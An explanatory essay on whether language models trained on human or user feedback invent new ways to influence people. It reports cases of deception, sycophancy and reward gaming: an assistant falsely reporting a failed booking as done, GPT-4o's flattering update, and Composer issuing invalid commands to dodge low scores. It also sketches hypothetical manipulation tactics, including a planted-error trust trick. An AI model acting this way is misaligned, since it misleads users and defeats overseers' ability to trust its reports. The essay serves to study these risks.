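# Do models trained on human feedback invent new ways to influence people?

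## How models are trained on approval, and why that can reward manipulation

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that learned to produce text from an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people. Before release, their developers train them further on human approval. People rate the answers, and the training makes highly rated answers more common. This method did much to turn the models into usable products, but it can also reward flattery and deceit, because these can win good ratings too. Researchers have found assistants that echo a user's mistaken opinions and, in simulations, assistants that report a booking as complete after it has failed. It is harder to establish whether models copy such tactics from people or come upon new ones in training, partly because of how they are trained.

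### The stages of training

Training begins by having a neural network predict the next word of a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to make that word more likely. Repeating this many times produces a base model, which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. A base model hasn't been trained to please people, but its training text includes sales copy, love letters, campaign speeches and fraudulent emails, and it can continue all of them.

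The second stage repeats the same training on narrower material, questions paired with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, whose three-step training method became standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write example answers, and trained the model on about 13,000 prompts with answers. After this stage, a model treats a question as something to answer.

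In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers instead of from examples. Given a prompt, it samples several answers, which differ because each word is chosen partly at random. A scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats. When the reward comes from human approval or a stand-in for it, this is feedback training, and the model before this training is the starting model.

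People cannot read answers as fast as a model produces them, so developers nearly always need a stand-in for human raters. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues then trained a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater would prefer. The chance that the first answer wins is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is its lead in score, so an answer with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time and one with a two-point lead about 88%. From then on, only the reward model scored the answers. It was a rough approximation of the raters' judgment. Reward models of this kind picked the preferred answer about 72% of the time for raters whose judgments they were trained on and about 70% for other raters, while raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

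Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward, which grew as the model's wording drifted from what the starting model was likely to write. Without a restraint like this, training can produce text that the reward model scores highly but people would not. Lambert gives the example of a model repeating rare words because they happen to raise the score. The penalty also discourages behavior that the starting model almost never showed, which would include new ways to influence people.

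The training method was rough but effective. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### Raters and users

The approval can come from paid raters or from the people who use the product, and the two groups see different things.

InstructGPT's raters had passed a screening test. They saw several answers side by side and followed written instructions to weigh truthfulness and harm. But Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that the raters could misjudge what a prompt's writer had wanted, because they had not written the prompts themselves.

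Users know what they wanted, but they usually see only one answer, have no instructions for judging it and seldom react. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from Meta's chatbot, and only about one message in a thousand received one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons developers still want such feedback: it is free, it reflects business goals, and it could help tailor the assistant to each person. Training on user feedback has since become fast, too. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releases a retrained version as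 often as every five hours.

Raters and users both miss things. Raters are often paid by the item, which gives them a reason to hurry, but more time does not always help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit. Users may not see what happened behind the assistant's message. In one scenario that Williams and colleagues built, an assistant tries to book a ticket with a software tool and the tool returns an error, but the user sees only the assistant's message. If that message reports success, the user can give it a thumbs-up before discovering that the booking failed.

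User feedback also lets a model learn more about the person judging it. When InstructGPT was trained, customers wrote the prompts and strangers scored the replies, so nothing in a prompt described the judge, and the model could learn little beyond what pleases raters on average. With user feedback, the person who writes the message also rewards the answer. Their opinions, mood and writing style all help predict what they will like, and a memory of past conversations adds more. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Some raters are in much the same position as users in this respect, however. Casper and colleagues note that Anthropic's raters held open-ended conversations with the models they were judging.

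### Four ways to answer one question

An influence tactic is any describable way of acting on a person that makes a wanted belief, choice or rating more likely. Many are harmless, such as giving a good reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny, while manipulation gets around or weakens the person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. The two definitions mostly cover the same cases, but a guilt trip can work even when its target recognizes it, so the first definition is more useful.

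Deception means causing a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues add that it must be deliberate, which is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can easily check what it intends. In an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, the computer scientist Scott Emmons offered a definition that avoids this problem. He said a system deceives if it induces a false belief in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. If trial and error in training settles on behavior that misinforms people because misinformed people give better ratings, that counts as deception, whatever goes on inside the system. The same approach can be used to define manipulation.

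Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a person more than the facts warrant. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) use the word more broadly, for any unwanted way of seeking approval. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, limit it to endorsing a user's view when that conflicts with accuracy or good judgment.

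An invented case shows how the four differ. A woman tells an assistant that she is about to quit her job and put her savings into a café. She has mentioned that her father thinks she never finishes anything. She attaches a budget that leaves out the rent for the three months before opening, and asks whether the plan is ready.

- Honest persuasion: the assistant points to the missing rent, does the sum, and shows that her savings run out before the first customer arrives. She can check the arithmetic, and if she changes her mind it is because the arithmetic held.
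- Sycophancy: the assistant calls the plan impressive and tells her that she is more than ready.
- Deception: the assistant writes that it has compared her figures with local rents and found them sound. It made no comparison, and she has no way to see that.
- Manipulation: the assistant brings up her father and asks whether she wants to be someone who stops at this point. Nothing in this is false. It works on shame, and the budget never comes up.

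The categories overlap. Unearned praise can leave a false belief behind, and Akbulut and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation. Still, each answer relies on something different. Praise requires only that the model pick up what she hopes to hear, the invented comparison relies on her not being able to see enough to check it, and the remark about her father would work only on her. A paid rater reading the same conversation would feel no shame, and might find the missing rent with the spreadsheet open, but could not catch the invented comparison any more easily than she could.

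On the day, she may well like any of the last three answers better than the first.

### The incentive argument

That possibility is the core of an argument that researchers have made in several forms. It has three premises:

1. Approval is an imperfect sign of quality.
2. Some answers raise approval without raising quality.
3. Training favors whatever raises approval.

Training will therefore reward some answers for their effect on the judge, and influence tactics are an obvious way to have such an effect. Casper and colleagues describe a gap between what is good and what people rate as good, which a model can exploit. Emmons gives the example of a child who has to clean the house and wins the parents' approval by sweeping the dirt under the couch, where they can't see it.

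An experiment on a live product showed that training can raise users' approval of a chatbot without improving its responses, though the behavior it learned in this case was not manipulative. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages users would react to with a heart, and mixed its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared the resulting chatbots on Meta's real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, though that score came from another reward model and not from people. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. It learned to do this because people tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing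 "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to have one.

Shapira and colleagues give a precise condition for the third premise, in an idealized model of training. Light training makes a behavior more common if, among the answers the starting model might give to a prompt, those that show the behavior have a higher average reward than those that don't. Under heavier training, a few answers with extreme scores can outweigh the averages. If the starting model nearly always answers in one way, training changes its behavior very little.

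Training on approval can reward manipulation, but other pressures act at the same time, so this argument doesn't settle what a model will learn. People also reward the truth. When Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons by human raters, they found that an answer was more likely to win, other things being equal, if it matched the user's views, and also if it was truthful. Developers add rewards for accuracy and safety too. These other rewards are not always enough. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried the update before launch had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI said that the use of these ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been holding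 sycophancy in check.

Jackson and colleagues argue for optimism because real users have work to finish and are hard to fool, and because a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That condition repeats the first premise. It may come close to holding for programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works, but the woman with the café has no such test until her money is gone. Even Composer's reward had gaps. Part of it came from the edits the model made to users' code, and at one point the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. The developers noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

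Training rewards an answer for its effect, whether the model learned the tactic from people or invented it, so the argument that influence will be rewarded doesn't show where a tactic comes from. The spread of "bye" is easy to trace, since the baseline model already used the word and training made it more frequent. Another of Composer's habits is harder to place. The developers at first discarded every example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, and Composer came to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a low score. Students who feign illness to miss an exam use the same general strategy but a different method, so whether Composer's habit is new depends on how specifically one describes it.

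The evidence has to show whether models trained on human feedback only recombine ways of influencing people that they learned from human writing, or also find new ones. In the first case, the flattery, pressure and lies were all in the training text, and the reward only selects and combines them. This fits what Lambert calls the elicitation view, that later training draws out what the base model already holds, although Lambert expects this to be true only when that training is light compared with what the leading developers now do. In the second case, a model discovers, by trial and error with human judges, a way of influencing people that no one had written down.

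## What it means for a tactic to be absent from human data

"Human data" can mean three things: the text a model learned from, the answers the starting model gives when researchers sample it, and everything people do to influence one another, whether or not anyone writes it down. A tactic can be missing from one of these and present in another, so anyone who says a model invented a tactic has to specify which of them it was missing from.

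### The text, the starting model and human practice

If a tactic is absent from the training text, the model can't have copied it. Absence is hard to check, because developers rarely publish the text and nobody could read it all. The word "absent" is also ambiguous, since a text can describe a tactic without showing it in use. A criminology textbook may explain that swindlers cut their victims off from friends without quoting any message they used to do it.

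If a tactic is absent from the starting model's answers, feedback training added something, but the tactic may still have been in the human text the model learned from. A fraud described once, in an old court record, may never appear in the answers, however many researchers sample. Developers also often teach a model to avoid manipulation before feedback training starts, which can hide tactics that the base model would still write. Nor does finding a tactic in the answers prove that it was in the text, since models constantly write sentences that no person has written.

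Whether researchers find a tactic also depends on how many samples they draw. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and move 37 of their second game became a famous example of a machine finding what people had missed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing that move. If a language model produced a tactic at that rate, researchers would have a less than 1% chance of seeing it in 64 samples, about 63% in 10,000, and more than 99% in 50,000. Researchers therefore use the term effective support for the set of behaviors a model produces often enough to be found in a feasible number of samples. They estimate it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

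Human practice is the broadest of the three, and most of it leaves no record. It includes how a market trader reads a hesitating customer and how a child works on a tired parent. It doesn't include everything in the text, however, because writers also invent methods no one has ever used, such as mind control in science fiction.

Philosophers draw similar distinctions about human creativity. Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to her but not new in history. Boden would give her less credit if an adult had first slipped the key ideas into the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) adds the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's condition that the maker did not copy the idea, so Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz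 got there first. A researcher would examine the training text to judge whether a model copied a tactic, the starting model to judge whether the tactic is new to the model, and human practice to judge whether it is new in history.

These questions matter to different people. A developer who hopes to remove a tactic by filtering the training text needs to know whether that text contained it. A developer deciding whether to change the feedback training needs to know whether the model already used the tactic before that training. Users are better off if the tactic is old, because people may already have warnings, proverbs and laws against it.

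### Four grades of novelty

The starting model is the best baseline for grading what feedback training added, because researchers can examine it more directly than the text or human practice. The example of the woman with the café illustrates most of the grades.

- Amplification: training makes frequent a tactic that the starting model already produced, however rarely. The starting model tells one owner of an unready business plan in 500 that it is ready, and the trained model tells most of them. To place a tactic here, researchers must find it among the starting model's answers in the same circumstances.
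- Retargeting: training attaches a known tactic to new circumstances or to a particular kind of person. The starting model occasionally brings up a disapproving parent, whoever the user is, while the trained model does it only to people who sound ashamed. The overall rate may not change at all. The evidence is that the tactic now depends on a cue that made no difference before.
- Composition: training joins known elements into a tactic that the starting model did not produce within a feasible number of samples. The trained model plants a small error in her budget, lets her catch it, thanks her warmly, and uses the trust it has gained to pass off a much larger false figure. The starting model can perform each step when someone asks for it, but never strings them together unprompted.
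- New element: the tactic, or a part of it, is something the starting model could not carry out even when asked for it alone. Researchers would have to ask in several ways, with examples, and see it fail each time.

A café example of a new element is hard to give, because a current model can at least attempt almost anything a person can describe in a sentence. Any example clear enough to include here would probably belong to another grade.

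Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, makes nearly the same distinctions for reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning can amplify whole solutions that the starting model already reaches. If the model has the parts of a solution but not the whole, it faces a composition problem, and if a part is missing, it may first need other training to supply it. According to Qu, amplification mainly improves the trained model's success on a single try and adds little when the trained and starting models both get many tries, while successful composition improves single-try and many-try success. This scheme has no counterpart to retargeting, since the solution to a math problem doesn't depend on who asks.

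Qu's experiments also show how easily a researcher could wrongly grade a result as composition. The experiments used three small language models and puzzles that combined two operations on a string of five digits. One operation moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. A version of Gemma-3-1B that had learned each operation separately solved none of 150 test puzzles in 64 tries at each. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded on about 48% of tries. However, the training logs showed that the model had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training puzzles at least once, so the training had a few successes to amplify.

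A researcher who tests for an operation only by asking for it directly can make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model lacks it. Some models had been shown the second operation only inside 300 worked combinations. They almost always failed when Qu asked for that operation alone, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions.

### How finely to describe a tactic

Whether a tactic counts as new depends on how broadly it is described. A lie classed as "deception" can't be new, but a lie compared word by word with earlier ones nearly always is. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, met this problem when they searched for chess ideas that people did not have in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble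 existing ideas, because words already carry those ideas. They therefore represented each idea as a pattern in the program's internal activity, and kept it only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. Chess players have recorded their games and results for centuries, but most conversations in which one person persuades another leave no such record.

Another of their tests is easier to apply to influence. They kept an idea only if a second player could learn it from examples and apply it in new positions. They then tried some of the ideas on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 new ones afterwards. By the same standard, a good description of an influence tactic lets a second person or model get the same effect with different words on different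 people. "Deception" is too vague for this and a transcript is too specific, but "let someone catch a small error, then get a large one past them" would work. Researchers also need to settle the description before they see the results, because otherwise they can make a tactic seem new or old by rewording it.

Sorting messages into a fixed list of known tactics makes a study less likely to identify new ones. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), ChatGPT-4o sorted sentences from persuasive conversations into 14 known strategies, such as appeals to emotion or scarcity, plus a category for greetings and chit-chat. In a scenario about donations, about half the sentences went into the chit-chat category. Most of them surely belonged there, but any unlisted tactic would also have been labeled either as chit-chat or as the most similar known strategy.

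### What people mistake for novelty

Developers may call a behavior new when they only mean that they did not intend it. Meta did not want a chatbot that said goodbye at every turn, and OpenAI did not want one that endorsed users' anger, but people often do both.

A tactic's sudden appearance is also weak evidence that training created it. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) show that reinforcement learning can produce an abrupt change merely by shifting probability among answers that the model already gives. Their argument uses the idealized case where training finds the best trade-off between reward and a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the first answer's lead in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a manipulative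 answer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and competes with a single ordinary one, its probability is still below 2% when d/β is 5, but reaches about 10% at 7 and about 86% at 11. Someone watching only the most common answer would see no change until the manipulative answer overtook the ordinary one, even though the model already gave it occasionally before training.

A model that outperforms every human hasn't necessarily found a new tactic either. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman performance: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. Only the last two could involve a new tactic. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI only tied with coached expert debaters when limited to human speed and message length, which suggests that its usual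 lead came from supplying more information faster.

### Four hard cases

An app might ask for a rating after every tenth message, and its chatbot might learn to save its praise for just before the request. Training could produce this without any planning by the model if late praise raised ratings more than early praise did. If the starting model spread its praise evenly, this is retargeting. If it already praised people at the end of a conversation, training may only have amplified the habit. Researchers could move the request to the sixth message and see whether the praise moves with it. They should also check whether the chatbot has become colder in the earlier messages to make the last one feel warmer, which would combine two tactics into one. People have long done all of this, as when some waiters become more charming shortly before the bill comes.

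Suppose a chatbot runs an old confidence trick on a million people. It tells each person that a wealthy prisoner needs a small sum for a bribe and will repay it many times over. Swindlers have used this script for centuries, and a model can write it on request. The chatbot never gets bored or careless and can wait a year for a reply, so it could do far more harm than any swindler. But if the starting model sometimes produced the trick, the grade is still amplification. A new tactic might still appear across the conversations. For instance, the chatbot might get thousands of victims to vouch for the scheme to one another, on a scale that no gang of accomplices could match. Researchers would miss this if they read the transcripts one at a time.

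A phrase that raises ratings for no reason anyone can state is harder to grade. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a precedent, a vaccination experiment that assigned nearly 700,000 pharmacy patients to one of 22 text-message treatments or to no message. The best treatment told patients that a flu shot was "waiting for you". Analysis of the messages showed that language suggesting ownership generally helped, and follow-up experiments found that the message also conveyed exclusivity. The winning phrase thus resembles a shop assistant's "I've put one aside for you."

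Researchers might eventually find a similar explanation for a phrase that came from feedback training. They should first check that the phrase works on people, because it could raise a reward model's score without influencing anyone. Even if it does work, the grades become hard to apply. Any model can repeat the phrase if someone dictates it, but that request already contains the discovery. A fairer request would describe how the phrase works, which nobody can do. If the phrase turns up among the starting model's answers, training has amplified it, yet the fact that it works may be new to everyone. Boden says that people keep a chance combination of ideas only if they can find some sensible link between them, whereas feedback training keeps whatever raises the reward, even without such a link.

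The last case is a tactic that all professional swindlers know but have never written down. A model that arrives at it through feedback did not copy it, and the tactic may be new to the model, but it is not new in history. It counts as composition if the starting model had the parts, and as a new element if it didn't. The case also shows why nobody can prove that a tactic is new to humanity. Researchers can ask swindlers whether they know it, and a yes would show that it isn't new, but a no would only mean that those swindlers didn't know it or didn't want to say.

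### How much people already know about influence

The evidence needed to support a claim of novelty depends partly on how likely the claim was to begin with. One argument that new tactics are unlikely is that human writing already covers nearly every way to influence people. Chatbots work on the same human minds that people have tried to influence for as long as they have talked, with food, sex, money and power at stake. People copy the tactics that work, and much of this has been published in sales manuals, trial records, advice columns and novels of seduction.

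Go offers a rough test of how much people leave undiscovered after long practice. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyzes 118,348 games that people played between 1600 and 2024. Players had tried 256 pairs of first moves, and eight of these accounted for 90% of games. Players' openings changed sharply in 2018, after superhuman programs arrived, but then returned to their earlier pace of change, and no new families of openings appeared. Beheim concludes that later programs, which learned without any human games, largely converged on human play.

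The same history also supports the opposite view. Beheim notes that the programs changed many standard sequences within the old families, and that people and machines together have explored only a tiny fraction of possible games. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top player, as saying after his 3–0 loss to AlphaGo in 2017, "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". Both views can be right if the broad plans were old and many of the details were new. The chess ideas that Schut and colleagues found fit this pattern, since they often combined familiar elements in ways that broke human rules of thumb, as when AlphaZero gave up its queen for a slow gain in position.

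Go players have one advantage over persuaders because they always learn who won. The opposing argument starts from the fact that no person has ever had as many trials or as much feedback as a chatbot. A salesperson who talks to 20 customers a day for 40 years has about 200,000 conversations, forgets most of them, and can never repeat one with a different opening line. A popular chatbot can have more conversations than that in a day, and its developers can compare many answers to the same message.

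Persuaders also seem to learn less from experience than one would expect. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked political professionals and members of the public to predict how well campaign messages would work. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that the professionals did no better across 172 messages on 21 issues. But in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople, though every group overestimated the effects.

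Organizations, unlike individuals, have had large volumes of trials for years, so volume alone is not new. *LOLA* (2024) draws on an archive from the website Upworthy of 32,487 tests of headlines and images, which were shown about 538 million times. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 political advertisements that campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. But people had to make each headline and advertisement, and Upworthy tried only about four headlines per article on average. In feedback training, the model writes its own variants, and each round builds on the most successful variants from the last. The model can also learn from whole conversations, where each message responds to what the person has just said. However, if only one message in a thousand gets a reaction, most of a chatbot's trials provide nothing to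 learn from, and training can't reward a tactic that the model never produces.

The argument from long practice is most convincing for the elements of influence, such as flattery, shame, false urgency and borrowed authority, and the argument from volume for how to combine them, when to use them and on whom. Together they make it more plausible that a model would retarget or combine known elements than invent a new one.

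If people have already found nearly every way to influence each other, then con artists, therapists and sales trainers should recognize almost every tactic in a trained model's transcripts. The starting model should produce the same tactics when researchers sample it heavily or ask for them, and further training should soon stop producing new ones. If volume matters more, new tactics should keep appearing, especially with long conversations and user feedback. The experts might still recognize every piece of these tactics, but they would do badly at guessing which conversations had won the highest ratings.

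## What reinforcement learning can add to a model that has read human text

Many researchers think that reinforcement learning only changes how often a language model does things it could already do. If they are right, feedback training can make an influence tactic the model already had common, but can't produce a new one. Researchers have tested the idea mostly on mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can check the answers. Their results differ, largely because their models differed before reinforcement learning began.

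### The reweighting argument

The argument starts from the drift penalty that developers subtract from the reward. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. The penalty is the average of these logarithms over the trained model's answers, multiplied by a number β. Suppose training finds the best possible balance between a high reward and a low penalty. At that balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so every answer's reward, minus β times its logarithm, must come to the same number. Solving for the new probability gives the general formula from which Li and Liu derive the change in odds described earlier:

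q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is one possible answer. The starting model gives that answer with probability p₀(y | x), and the trained model gives it with probability q(y | x). R(x, y) is the answer's reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. Z(x) is the number that makes the trained model's probabilities add up to one.

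Suppose an influence tactic starts with a probability of one in a million and earns one point more reward than every other answer. If β is 0.1, training multiplies its odds by e^10, about 22,000, and its probability rises to about 2%. If β is 0.05, the multiplier is e^20, about 485 million, and the tactic appears in 99.8% of answers. It appears in half of answers when β is about 0.072.

According to this formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward. An answer that starts with zero probability therefore stays at zero whatever its reward, and two answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities. This seems to imply that the trained model can do only what the starting model already did, even if rarely.

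### What the formula leaves out

Reinforcement learning cannot raise a probability of zero, but this rules out almost nothing, because a language model never gives any string a probability of exactly zero. It calculates the chance of each next word with a function whose output is always positive, so even a tactic that nobody has thought of has some tiny probability in the starting model. For example, a message of 200 words, each with a 1% chance, has a probability of 1 in 10^400.

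The real limit comes from sampling. The formula describes where training would end if it could weigh every possible answer, but actual training learns only from the answers it samples. In one experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for 450 steps, with eight answers to each of 128 prompts at every step, or about 461,000 answers in total. They used no drift penalty, and without one the formula predicts that the answer with the highest reward takes over completely. But even if the tactic had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in every answer, it would have only a 37% chance of appearing at all during the run.

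*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model usually learns nothing from a problem when none of its sampled answers succeeds. Training can therefore reward only answers within the model's effective support, meaning those it is likely enough to produce during sampling. This range depends on the prompts, the number of samples, and how the system chooses among likely words.

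### Chains of small rewarded steps

Training can still produce answers that the starting model would almost never give, because it samples from the current model, which earlier rewards have already changed. Suppose a tactic consists of four moves, and the starting model makes each one independently in one answer out of 100, so all four appear together in one answer out of 100 million. If only the complete sequence earns a reward, training will almost certainly never find it. But if each move earns a small extra reward once the earlier ones are in place, training first makes the first move common. The second then appears with it in one answer out of 100 and becomes common too, and the same happens with the third and fourth.

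The complete sequence had a nonzero probability under the starting model, so the formula still holds. But researchers who drew a million samples from that model would have had only a 1% chance of seeing the sequence.

Training can fail to produce the chain if one of the steps lowers reward on its own. In the café example of composition, thanking the woman for catching an error might improve the assistant's rating, but the planted error alone would probably lower it. Training might still produce the chain because models make mistakes anyway. If an assistant first learned to respond charmingly to corrections, conversations with a small mistake could start to get higher ratings than flawless ones, and training would then make small mistakes more common.

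### The same solutions, found sooner

To see whether reinforcement learning adds anything, researchers give the starting model and the trained model many tries at the same problems. They compare the two by pass@k. To estimate it for a problem, they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

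C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For example, three correct answers in 256 give a pass@1 of about 1% and a pass@64 of about 58%. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the starting model's pass@k should catch up with the trained model's as k grows.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on a single try than their base models, but fewer when both were given many tries. This held in mathematics, code and questions about images, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% of a set of olympiad-level problems on a single try and 69.1% within 256 tries. After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 28.3% on a single try and 63.9% within 256. On AIME24, a set of 30 contest problems, the base model solved 23. Another trained version of it solved 19, all of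 them among those 23.

A model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right by luck, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the answers. On one benchmark, the base model solved 25 problems in less than 5% of its tries at each. For 24 of these, at least one answer contained correct reasoning. They also found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did better than the base model at every number of tries. Training on another model's transcripts could likewise teach a model an influence tactic that it would never have sampled itself.

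The trained models may have lost some solutions because their answers became more alike. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. In 16 answers to a problem, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average, and the trained model used 3.2. Training raised success on 120 contest problems from 10.0% to 19.3% on a single try, but within 256 tries the two models solved almost the same share, 61.6% and 61.4%.

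Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the single-try gain. They had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's top choice for the next word wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised success to 18.4% and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised success to 13.2%.

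Simple rules could not replace the trained model's choices. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas cut the base model's success to 4.5%. Making the base model's likely answers even more likely did not consistently help on contest problems either. The base model could already write "Wait" and check its work, but training improved its choice of when to do so. A similar gain in influence, in which a model learns when familiar flattery works, would be retargeting.

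The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of problems within 256 tries, more than the trained model alone. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove training created new lines of reasoning, because the mixture is a different way of producing text and no finite number of tries can show everything a model might write.

### When training combines old skills

Artificial tasks test composition more clearly, because researchers can control which skills a model has learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that transform strings of text and taught a model to apply each one. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that required applying one function to the result of another, something they had never shown it. The model learned to do this, and it also solved combinations of more than two functions, which the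 training had not included. It transferred the skill to a different task once it had been taught that task's basic operations. Next-word training on the same data produced none of these results.

For the model to learn to combine functions, the reward had to depend on combining them. When Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on single functions, the model became excellent at those but still could not combine them.

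They also criticize the pass@k evidence, arguing that training seems to add nothing only on tasks where the base model already does well given enough tries. This is fair for some benchmarks. On one that Yue and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of problems within 256 tries before any reinforcement learning, which left little to gain. But this argument doesn't explain the result on the olympiad problems, where the base model failed to solve almost a third and the trained model failed to solve more.

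Other attempts to teach composition have had mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practiced two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but nearly always failed on problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to chain three to five calculations only if earlier training had included examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do every part. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning taught models to reuse familiar sub-calculations in unfamiliar arrangements, but they remained unreliable on some arrangements.

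### A model whose whole training text is known

Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which might already have learned to combine operations from its training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* and avoid it by generating all the training text. They invented a language of 20 symbols with rules for expanding a symbol into a longer string or shrinking the string back. They trained a small model from scratch to predict text that applied one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to shrink long strings to a single symbol, rewarding it only for ending on the right one. A limit on answer length made the harder problems impossible to solve one rule at a time, so the model needed shortcuts that did not appear in the training text.

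Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 tries, and none at the two hardest levels. Afterwards, it solved problems at those levels within 16 tries. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, so they could check every step. Some steps were valid shortcuts that combined rules. For example, if one rule shrinks "ae" to "c" and another shrinks "bc" to "a", a shortcut can shrink "bae" directly to "a". Such shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single-rule steps by about round 12,500.

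The model probably developed its shortcuts through a chain of small steps. The old rules solved 60% of the training problems, so it could earn rewards before it had any shortcuts. The two hardest levels never appeared in training. Shortcuts developed reliably only if the starting text often showed several shrinking steps in a row. When the text contained shrinking steps about as often but in shorter runs, the model developed few shortcuts.

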